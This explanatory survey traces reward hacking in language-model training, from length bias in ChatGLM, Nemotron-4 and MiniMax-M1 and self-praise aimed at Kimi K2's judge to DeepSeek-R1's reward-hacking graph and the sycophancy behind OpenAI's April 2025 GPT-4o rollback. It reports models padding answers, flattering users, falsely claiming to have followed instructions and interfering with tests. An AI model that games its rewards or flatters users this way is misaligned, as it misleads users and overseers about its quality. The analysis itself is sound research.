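Four reports describe exploits in enough detail to follow. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training behind ChatGLM, a free assistant from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) covers a 340-billion-parameter model from the chip maker NVIDIA. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) covers a trillion-parameter general model from Moonshot AI, also a Chinese company.

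| Report | Problem | How the developer noticed | Main change | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Reward for length | Known bias in human comparisons | Length-balanced training pairs | Response lengths before and after training |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | Reward for length | Comparison of reward model designs | Separate scores for five qualities | Raters' opinions of response length |
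| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | Overfitting to ranked pairs | One benchmark rose while others fell | Targets that reflect the size of the score gap | Benchmark scores after each stage |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Reward for length | Analysis of reinforcement learning runs | Recalibration of the reward model during training | None |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Reward for flattery and self-praise | Not stated | Written rules for the judge | None |

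### Why length is the usual exploit

Raters often prefer a longer answer because it covers more of the question, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. If the longer response won 60% of the comparisons in a dataset, a reward model that only counted words would be right 60% of the time. Zhipu's best reward model matched people's choices just 65% of the time. Adding words is also easier than reasoning better, so Wang and colleagues expect training to favour surface features such as length.

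In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already found that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer outputs in three research settings. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over supervised training. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which picked up length biases from the preference data.

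A policy that learns to give longer answers has improved if users want the extra detail. Growth in response length is evidence of overoptimization only if it continues after the extra text has stopped helping.

### ChatGLM: balancing the training pairs

Zhipu tried to remove the length bias before training its reward model. It had 221,866 human comparisons, and it processed them in three steps:

1. For each pair, calculate the difference in length between the two responses.
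2. Group pairs with similar differences into buckets.
3. Within each bucket, balance the number of pairs that the longer response won against the number that it lost.

For example, a bucket might hold 1,000 pairs in which one response was 100 to 120 tokens longer, and the longer one might have won 700 of them. Keeping only 300 of those wins and all 300 losses would make length useless for predicting the winner in that bucket, but it would discard 400 comparisons, some of which the longer response may have deserved to win. Narrow buckets work better because in a wide one, the longer response could still win most of the pairs with the largest length differences.

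Zhipu then trained models of two sizes, using either PPO or DPO. It used the reward model to help choose the DPO pairs, so both methods depended on that model's scores. The table shows response lengths and results on AlignBench, a set of Chinese questions whose answers GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. The percentages in the table are calculated from the token counts, because the percentages printed in the paper do not match those counts.

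| Model | Average length in tokens | Change | AlignBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters, supervised only | 255.3 | – | 4.58 |
| With DPO | 427.5 | +67% | 4.80 |
| With PPO | 237.4 | −7% | 4.90 |
| 32 billion parameters, supervised only | 305.6 | – | 6.37 |
| With DPO | 410.9 | +34% | 6.68 |
| With PPO | 379.6 | +24% | 6.75 |

Hou and colleagues write that every trained model gave longer responses than its supervised version, but their figures show that the small PPO model's responses became slightly shorter. That model also outscored the small DPO model with responses little more than half as long, so its improvement can't have come from length. The larger models' responses did get longer, and the researchers acknowledge that this might explain part of those models' gains in creative writing, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

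People also preferred the larger PPO model to the supervised one, by 30% to 15% with the rest tied. The split was 40% to 8% for creative writing but only 16% to 14% for mathematics. These results show no decline, although human judges may also favor longer answers. The paper doesn't include a reward model trained on unbalanced pairs, so it can't show how much the balancing helped.

Zhipu also subtracted a reference answer's score from the reward for each response to the same prompt. Its reward model gave systematically higher scores on some tasks than on others regardless of answer quality, and the subtraction removes that difference. It doesn't remove length bias, because a response longer than the reference answer would still earn extra reward.

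The models also lost some abilities during reinforcement learning. One that had learned to call itself ChatGLM started to introduce itself as "an AI assistant", and models sometimes produced invalid JSON. Zhipu thought that either its reward model did not capture such details or the reinforcement learning prompts differed too much from the supervised data. It then kept training on a few human-written examples of these tasks during reinforcement learning.

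### Nemotron-4: separate scores and measured gaps

NVIDIA trained its reward model to predict five ratings instead of a single score, using 10,000 examples that human annotators had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward was a weighted sum of the five predictions. NVIDIA found that this method distinguished real helpfulness from features such as length better than training on comparisons between responses did.

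With separate outputs, the developer can decide how much length should count. Suppose two answers both score 3 for helpfulness, but one scores 4 for verbosity and the other 2. With weights of 1 on helpfulness and −0.2 on verbosity, their rewards are 2.2 and 2.6, so the more concise answer gets the higher reward. The method fails if annotators rate wordy answers as more helpful, because the helpfulness score then includes the bias.

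NVIDIA had annotators judge the length of the finished model's answers to 136 prompts. They rated 79.4% of the answers about right and 20.1% too long, compared with 74.0% and 25.7% for a version of GPT-4. This is better evidence than a token count because it measures whether people wanted the extra text. However, it covers only the final model, so it doesn't show whether answers had become wordier during training.

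A different problem appeared when NVIDIA trained the policy with DPO, mostly on pairs that the reward model had ranked. With enough training, the policy tended to overfit, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with losses on others. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell steadily, even when the preferred response was good. DPO allows this because it rewards only the gap between them. If the preferred response becomes half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the gap still widens, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

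NVIDIA's first remedy was to keep training the policy to imitate the preferred responses as well. It then introduced a method called reward-aware preference optimization. DPO treats even a marginal preference as a hard label. The new method instead aims for a specific gap between the two responses' implied scores:

β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ≈ η[r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_l)]

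Here y_c is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, r is the reward model's score, and η is a constant that NVIDIA set to 1. If the reward model scores the preferred response 0.4 points higher, the policy should reproduce that gap, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the preferred response wins under the Bradley-Terry formula. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had used soft labels for the same purpose, but to train the reward model instead of training the policy directly.

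Benchmark scores after each stage give a rough picture of the effect:

| Stage | MT-Bench (conversation) | HumanEval (coding) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 7.99 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| New method, first round | 8.21 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| Second round | 8.31 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| Third round | 8.22 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

The new method's gains were uniform, as NVIDIA says, in the first round and over the three rounds together, but the coding score dipped in the second round and the conversation score in the third. Changes this small may be noise. The new method also used more data and started from the policy that DPO had produced, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method and how much from further training. The method also wouldn't correct a biased reward model, because a policy that matches the reward model's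 score gaps more closely will also match its mistakes.

### MiniMax-M1: a length bias that survived testing

To train on tasks with no single correct answer, such as creative writing, MiniMax used a generative reward model, a language model that writes a judgement before giving a score. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it −1 if it was worse, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better.

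MiniMax found that such reward models gave higher scores to long outputs than to possibly better short ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The coarse scale limits this problem because no response can score above 1, however long, but a policy can still raise its average score by padding answers that would otherwise lose to the reference.

The company first tried to fix the reward model before using it, by training it on responses with a wider range of lengths and quality, adding adversarial examples, and changing its architecture. But these measures often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. This fits earlier projects, in which reward models became less reliable as the policy changed.

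MiniMax monitored response length throughout the training of MiniMax-M1. If responses grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, the company immediately recalibrated the reward model. Length alone would have been a poor warning sign, since the model is supposed to reason at length and MiniMax later raised its output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. MiniMax also reshaped, clipped and normalized rewards to reduce the influence of extreme values.

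This disclosure is useful because it shows that checks made before training can miss a flaw that appears during training. But *MiniMax-M1* doesn't give the threshold for recalibration, the number of recalibrations, or a graph of length against reward, so readers cannot tell whether MiniMax caught the problem early or had to abandon long runs.

### Kimi K2: rules against flattering the judge

Moonshot AI used Kimi K2 to judge its own responses to open-ended requests. One copy of the model wrote several answers, and another ranked them by comparing pairs against written criteria. The general criteria rewarded clear answers, natural conversation and a neutral tone. Moonshot added two rules to eliminate reward hacking. Responses must not open with a compliment to the user, such as "Good question!", or explain why they are good.

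The second rule matters because a language model judge may accept a response's claims without checking them. An answer that ends by saying it has met every requirement can look more complete than the same answer without that sentence. Moonshot used a separate check to catch responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. It also kept updating the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that accuracy there would carry over to more subjective judgements.

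Moonshot did not report how often Kimi K2 had flattered the judge before the company added the rules. Later research suggests the concern was reasonable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with judges that had known biases. When a judge favoured self-praise or particular words, the policy's reward kept climbing while a score without the bias fell or levelled off. In two other settings, a biased judge did not lead to reward hacking. Affected models did worse on benchmarks for the task they had trained on. But some showed little decline on Arena-Hard, a general test of open-ended answers, so a developer who relied on a general benchmark could miss the problem.

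Moonshot warned that its own criteria could favour responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because the rules discouraged disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and the rubric rewarded a single direct answer. It said the model might therefore occasionally overstate its certainty, but it did not measure whether this happened.

In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena after more than 3,000 user votes. The ranking shows that people liked its answers, but it doesn't establish that the answers were correct, because earlier experiments found that human evaluators can prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

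### How the countermeasures work, and where they fail

**Length penalties** reduce the reward for long responses. Moonshot set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, then cut off and penalized any response that exceeded it. This prevents extreme length, but a policy can still pad its responses up to the limit. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a finer correction, which treats a score as true quality plus a bias that depends on length, then estimates the bias and subtracts it. If 100 extra tokens typically add 0.2 points without improving quality, a response that is 300 tokens longer than its rival loses 0.6 points. It is hard to determine how much of the longer response's original advantage was undeserved.

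**Better training data** can make the reward model less sensitive to length. *ChatGLM-RLHF* does not test this, but *RRM* (2024) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to resist superficial features. Each chose the best of 64 responses from Google's open-weight model Gemma 2, and a language model judge compared the choices with GPT-4's answers. The robust model's choices were 19% shorter and had a win rate of 56.5%, compared with 52.2% for the ordinary model's. Correcting for the judge's own preference for length widened the gap from 4.3 to 13.1 percentage points (60.4% compared with 47.3%).

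Reward clipping caps the score. With a cap of 3, responses that score 4 and 7 both earn 3, so a policy gains nothing by exaggerating whatever produced the 7. Clipping doesn't help with a bad response that scores 2.5, and it hides real differences among the best responses.

**Averaging reward models** works when they make different mistakes. If one of three models overrates a phrase by 3 points, the average overrates it by only 1, but if all three overrate length by the same amount, so does the average. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, combining reward models reduces overoptimization but doesn't fully eliminate reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?*, by Berant and others, had reached the same conclusion. Some developers average the models' parameters instead of their scores, which leaves only one model to run but can't correct shared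 errors either.

Early stopping limits how long the policy can exploit the reward, without changing the reward itself. It needs a second measure to show when to stop. For the first version of Gemma (2024), Google had a more capable language model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models. It used the results to choose training settings and, it said, to mitigate reward hacking. A judge that shares the reward model's biases would show the need to stop too late.

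### What the reports leave open

*GLM-4.5* (Zhipu, 2025) includes one of the few published curves relevant to overoptimization. It shows reward and an instruction-following benchmark score rising together during training, and it reports "mitigated reward hacking". The curve gives this claim some support, since it suggests that the reward was still tracking real skill when the run ended. However, Zhipu trained only on instruction following in this run, so the curve provides little evidence about a full run that also rewards style and helpfulness, where the reward is harder to check.

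None of the four reports in the first table compares the reward curve with human ratings from successive stages of training, which would be needed to show a decline. The reports establish that developers found exploitable flaws in reward models they were using for real products, but not how much those flaws damaged the released models. The disclosures also depend on what each company chose to look for and publish. Length may appear so often partly because it is easy to count, and a run may have involved reward hacking even if its report doesn't mention any.

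Safeguards are even harder to interpret, since a developer may add them only as a precaution. In *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on models that handle images and text, Zhipu warns that a coarse reward encourages shortcuts. It recommends testing the reward code separately for each subject and describes giving low rewards to repetitive text and to answers that mix Chinese and English.

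Zhipu's later work at least shows that the company did not consider the problem solved. *GLM-5* (2026) still describes reward models that output only a score as efficient but more susceptible to reward hacking, because a policy can exploit superficial patterns. Zhipu now combines them with generative reward models and rule-based rewards.

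## 2024–2025: Why reasoning training turned to rule-based rewards

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as RLHF with a rule-based reward in place of the reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method for its R1 models, released in January 2025, and gave reward hacking as its first reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks. It later published a graph of reward hacking from its own experiments. But the graph concerns a reward model for helpfulness, and DeepSeek had other good reasons to prefer rules.

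### DeepSeekMath: a learned reward built on a rule

A year earlier, DeepSeek still used a learned reward model for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward model also started from a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek based the reward model's training labels on whether answers were correct, so it learned to predict correctness rather than raters' preferences.

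A learned score can do things that a plain check of the final answer cannot. It can rank one wrong answer above another, and it can score each step of a solution. DeepSeek used these scores in a new algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it also used for its later models. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

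A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If one of four answers is correct, with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, A_i is 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

The paper includes a small comparison of rules and learned rewards, using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. It compares GRPO with a learned reward to a simpler method that fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers. GRPO did better on two benchmarks, and it did better when the learned reward scored each step than when it scored only the finished answer. But the two methods also differed in how they used the reward. The simpler one reinforced every correct answer equally and never penalized a wrong one, so GRPO might have done better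 with a rule-based reward as well.

DeepSeek also expected the reward model to become outdated as the policy changed. It tried two rounds of training, updating the reward model on the latest policy's answers mixed with 10% of the older data. Accuracy improved significantly, especially in the first round. DeepSeek warned that no reward signal is always reliable on complex tasks, noting that about 20% of the labels in the PRM800K dataset were wrong even though trained annotators had carefully marked the solution steps.

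### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

By the end of 2024, DeepSeek was using rule-based rewards wherever possible. It trained DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, this way because such rewards are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation" (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

DeepSeek used a reward model for the remaining questions. For questions with a free-form answer, the model judged whether the response matched a reference. For creative writing and other tasks with no definite answer, it judged the response without a reference. DeepSeek trained the model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each judgement, and said this helped reduce the risk of reward hacking on specific tasks. Its report includes no measurement of that risk.

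DeepSeek went further with R1-Zero, training the pretrained base of V3 with reinforcement learning alone, with no example answers first. One reward was for a correct answer and the other was for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Nature Asia (2025) gives the final figure as 77.9% in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

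| Model | Reward for reasoning tasks | Reward for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Reward model trained on answer checks | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rules where possible, with a reward model for free-form answers | Reward model trained on preferences |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules for accuracy and format | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules, including one for consistent language | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness |

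The models' development overlapped, so the table isn't a strict sequence. An internal version of R1 generated some of V3's training examples.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the team gave up learned rewards for reasoning. The January version says that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining it would take more computing resources and complicate training. The later version says the team had observed this susceptibility to reward hacking, and adds the graph.

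The January version also lists step-by-step reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts, although scoring steps had helped in the DeepSeekMath experiments. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. It also wrote that using a learned model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", citing Gao and colleagues. That paper used a synthetic stand-in for human preference and did not test step-by-step rewards, so it can't support the claim that reward hacking is inevitable.

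The team still thought such reward models were good at choosing the best of several finished responses, which optimizes less strongly against a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

### What large-scale training changes

DeepSeek's argument depends on scale, and the length of its runs makes it plausible. In one experiment, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for more than 10,000 steps with 512 responses per step, or over 5 million responses. Meta had stopped its PPO runs for Llama 2-Chat after at most 400 steps of the same size, or about 205,000 responses. In Anthropic's split experiment, the scores from two reward models began to diverge after about 150,000 responses. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a reasoning run clearly creates far more opportunities for a policy to exploit a reward model's errors.

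The KL penalty also restrains these long runs less. DeepSeek expected its policies to move far from their starting point over thousands of steps, so it periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest one. In the Qwen experiment, it did this every 400 steps and set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001. The penalty can still slow the policy's movement, but it doesn't limit the total distance. This does no harm if the reward stays accurate far from the starting point, but with a learned reward, it removes one of the few things that keep the policy near familiar responses.

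GRPO can make small errors in a learned score matter more because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a small gap can count as much as a large one. Suppose four answers are equally good, but a reward model scores three of them 3.0 and the other 3.1 because of its confident tone. After normalization, the confident answer gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values as if it were the only correct one. A rule would give all four the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

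A rule that compares a boxed number with an answer key also ignores the tone, length and formatting of the working, so the policy can't gain reward by changing them unless the change also affects the answer. A reward model scores the whole response, and any feature of it may shift the score. That score may also have no upper limit, whereas DeepSeek's accuracy rule gives a correct answer a reward of 1, which is the maximum.

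DeepSeekMath's learned reward model approximated an answer check that the company already had. Retraining the model as the policy changed would at best keep it close to that check. Using the check directly avoids the retraining but gives up the model's finer scores.

### R1's reward hacking graph

DeepSeek still used reward models in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because R1 was meant to be a pleasant general assistant as well as a good reasoner. That stage used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and learned rewards for general requests.

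The helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses, balanced so that the preferred and rejected responses were of similar length. DeepSeek's published prompt for comparing responses instructs a language model to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two responses and consider whether they are concise. During R1's training, the reward model scored only the final summary the user sees, which kept it from interfering directly with the reasoning.

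The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, despite these precautions, the team observed reward hacking when it used the helpfulness reward model. The graph shows that as training continued, the reward rose while performance fell on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

The graph covers about 700 steps. Its reward axis runs from 3 to 5, and its performance axis, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, runs from 28% to 36%. The reward therefore rose by at most about 2 points, and the solve rate fell by at most about 8 percentage points. A fall from 36% to 28% would still be substantial, because the model would solve over a fifth fewer problems.

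DeepSeek responded by using learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The team warned that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

This is one of the few published cases in which the developer of a widely used model shows a reward rising while a measure of ability falls. The reward model was not much smaller than the policy, and the training pairs were balanced for length, so neither a small reward model nor an obvious length bias explains the problem. Size and balancing may still have reduced it, since the graph has no run without them for comparison. The dataset was also fairly small, at about 5% of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2-Chat.

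However, a helpfulness reward isn't meant to measure skill at programming contests. The fall on Codeforces could mean that the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors, or that training on everyday requests was displacing a skill they don't need while producing responses that users would have liked better. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the fall to responses that scored well but departed from what people prefer, but it shows no human ratings of the same checkpoints alongside the graph.

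The paper also shows that a benchmark score can fall without the model exploiting a flaw in the reward. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, so for R1 the team added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent, as intended, and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. The team accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read, which the coding benchmark didn't measure.

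The other result comes from safety training. R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. The team says the safety training made R1 refuse certain questions, and that it could have scored over 70% without it. Whether these refusals are a fault depends on which questions DeepSeek wanted R1 to refuse.

The graph is good evidence that training against the helpfulness reward damaged coding ability, but weaker evidence that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Human ratings of chat responses from several points along the 700 steps would distinguish reward hacking from the loss of an unrelated skill. A second run on the same prompts with a different reward would also help.

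A week after its release, R1 shared first place in public voting on Chatbot Arena, under a setting that tries to separate the influence of style from content. The short preference stage evidently did not produce an assistant that people disliked. The ranking covers only the finished model, so it can't show what another 300 steps would have done.

### Would DeepSeek have chosen rules anyway?

The graph is better evidence for keeping the preference stage short than for avoiding learned rewards in reasoning training. It shows a reward model that scored helpfulness, while the decision to avoid learned rewards concerned models that score mathematics or code. The paper has no similar graph of a policy exploiting a learned reward for mathematics.

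No developer appears to have published a full-scale comparison of learned and rule-based rewards for reasoning. Such a comparison would train the same starting model on the same problems with the same algorithm, once with each reward, and track accuracy on problems outside the training set. The DeepSeekMath experiment comes closest among DeepSeek's papers, but it used a small model, and the two methods it compared differed in more than the reward.

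This experiment would need no human raters, because an answer key would serve as the gold standard. But a developer who has the answers can train on them directly and has no practical need for a proxy reward model. Developers therefore have the least reason to risk overoptimization on the tasks where it is easiest to measure.

Accuracy alone might have justified the turn to rule-based rewards. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly chose them because they were accurate and reliable and kept training stable. The survey also attributes reward hacking to the inaccuracies of reward models, so seeking accuracy and avoiding reward hacking are partly the same reason. They differ when a reward model's errors are random, because such errors slow training without giving the policy a flaw to exploit.

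Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* adds that people's reading preferences are subjective and therefore an awkward target for reinforcement learning, whereas anyone can verify the answer to a mathematics problem. Using an answer key thus avoids both the gap between raters and developers and the gap between the model and raters.

Computing requirements also favored rule-based rewards. A helpfulness model with R1's architecture has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had to load it into memory to score each batch of responses. Retraining a model of that size whenever the policy changed would have added a second large training job. The rule-based checks needed no model in GPU memory, but they were slow to run, so the engineers scheduled them to overlap with other work.

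These reasons make the switch to rule-based rewards weak evidence about how serious reward model overoptimization is. DeepSeek listed reward hacking as its first reason, and there is little reason to doubt that the concern was real. But a company with an accurate alternative that required few resources would probably have switched even if the problem had been mild. DeepSeek's handling of general requests is stronger evidence, because it had no such alternative there and chose to stop training early.

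### What a checker misses

Rules are easier to trust than reward models, but they also make errors. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* examines both kinds of checker in mathematical training and finds limitations and vulnerabilities in each. A simple program may reject a correct answer because the policy wrote 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2. When DeepSeek selected mathematics solutions for R1's first set of training examples, it used algebra software to compare expressions, which avoids many of these mistakes.

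A rule can also reward flawed reasoning. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. A policy that guesses at random would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Sound reasoning should still earn more over many attempts, but the rule does not directly penalize a bad argument that reaches the right option.

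For code, a rule-based reward is only as reliable as the tests it uses. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems for R1's initial training examples, but the contest sites don't publish their original tests, so the company had an earlier model write programs to generate new ones. It used solutions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed solutions known to be wrong. This takes considerable work, and a program with an unusual bug might still pass. With real software, a policy may also be able to interfere with the tests, as later frontier models have done.

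R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and neither its accuracy rule nor its format rule penalized these faults. This was hardly reward hacking, because the answers were right and the reward measured correctness as intended, but the developers wanted more than correct answers. They fixed much of the problem with a few thousand readable examples and the language reward, and they used preference rewards for the qualities that no program could measure.

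The need for a checkable answer also affects which tasks a developer trains on. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. It also had no rule for scoring writing. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes training at the same scale on tasks without a reliable check as an open problem, because a policy can find shortcuts when a model assigns the reward.

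## 2023–2025: User approval as a reward, and the GPT-4o rollback

Developers who train for tone still depend on people's approval, but people sometimes approve of a response because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' ratings. In 2023, Anthropic had studied how reward models affect sycophancy, with mixed results.

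### Sycophancy and Claude 2's reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Three of their measures were:

- **Feedback sycophancy:** how much kinder the assistant's comments on a text are when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
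- **Answer sycophancy:** how much the assistant's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
- **Mimicry sycophancy:** how often the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, although it can name the real poet when asked.

To test whether optimization strengthened these habits, the researchers used the reward model that Anthropic had trained for Claude 2. Its training data combined human comparisons for helpfulness with a language model's judgements of harmlessness. In one experiment, the researchers used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. In another, they measured sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

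Best-of-n sampling reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased feedback and mimicry sycophancy. Mimicry may have moved in opposite directions under the same reward model because the two experiments used different starting models and prompts. When an older model with 52 billion parameters was trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

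Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it.

The same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers placed before each conversation a short exchange in which the user asked for an honest response and the assistant agreed. The model could evidently tell the responses apart, but it didn't give honesty enough weight by default.

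The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects a preference for detail, since the bare correction included no explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. More ratings from the same kind of worker would therefore not fully correct the reward model.

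### Do raters prefer agreement?

The comparisons used to train the reward model offer some evidence that raters reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 qualities, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single quality changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

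This result is harder to interpret because agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) classified users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

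There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferences on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment went against it by 2.3 points. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to the ratings that ChatGPT collects, because its voters are ordinary users choosing the answer they like.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a reward with such exceptions changes a policy. For a prompt containing a false claim, light optimization changes the policy's probability of agreeing by roughly

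k × p(1 − p) × (r_agree − r_correct)

In this formula, p is the starting policy's probability of agreeing, the two r terms are the average rewards for agreeing and correcting, and k is the strength of optimization, which is 1 divided by the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a policy agrees 30% of the time, the average reward is 0.5 points higher for agreeing than for correcting, and k is 0.2. The probability of agreeing rises by 0.2 × 0.21 × 0.5, or about 2 percentage points. If the reward is 0.5 points higher for correcting instead, the probability of agreeing falls by about the same amount.

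Whether optimization increases or reduces sycophancy depends on which kind of response scores higher for a given kind of prompt, so one reward model can reduce some forms of sycophancy while increasing others. This plausibly explains part of Anthropic's mixed results. A policy that almost never agrees with a false claim has little sycophancy to amplify, because p(1 − p), where p is the probability of agreeing, is close to zero. Under strong optimization, however, a few sycophantic responses with extremely high scores can come to dominate, even if corrections score better on average.

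### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model gave absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

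Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had previously kept sycophancy in check.

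In a hypothetical example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the policy writes a frank reply and a flattering one. At first, training combines a primary reward for quality, weighted 70%, with a reward for following instructions, weighted 30%. The developer then adds a reward for a predicted thumbs-up, weighted 30%, and reduces the other two weights to 49% and 21%.

| Invented scores | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
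|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Following instructions | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total with two rewards | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Total with three rewards | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The frank reply scores higher than the flattering one under the first mixture but lower under the second, although the replies are unchanged and the primary reward is still higher for the frank one. In this example, the order reverses once the new reward's weight exceeds about 26%.

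Testing each change separately can miss such a reversal. The frank reply starts with a lead of 0.18. If two changes each reduce that lead by 0.10, the frank reply still wins after either one alone, but it loses by 0.02 when the developer combines them.

### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model tracked sycophancy specifically, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users.

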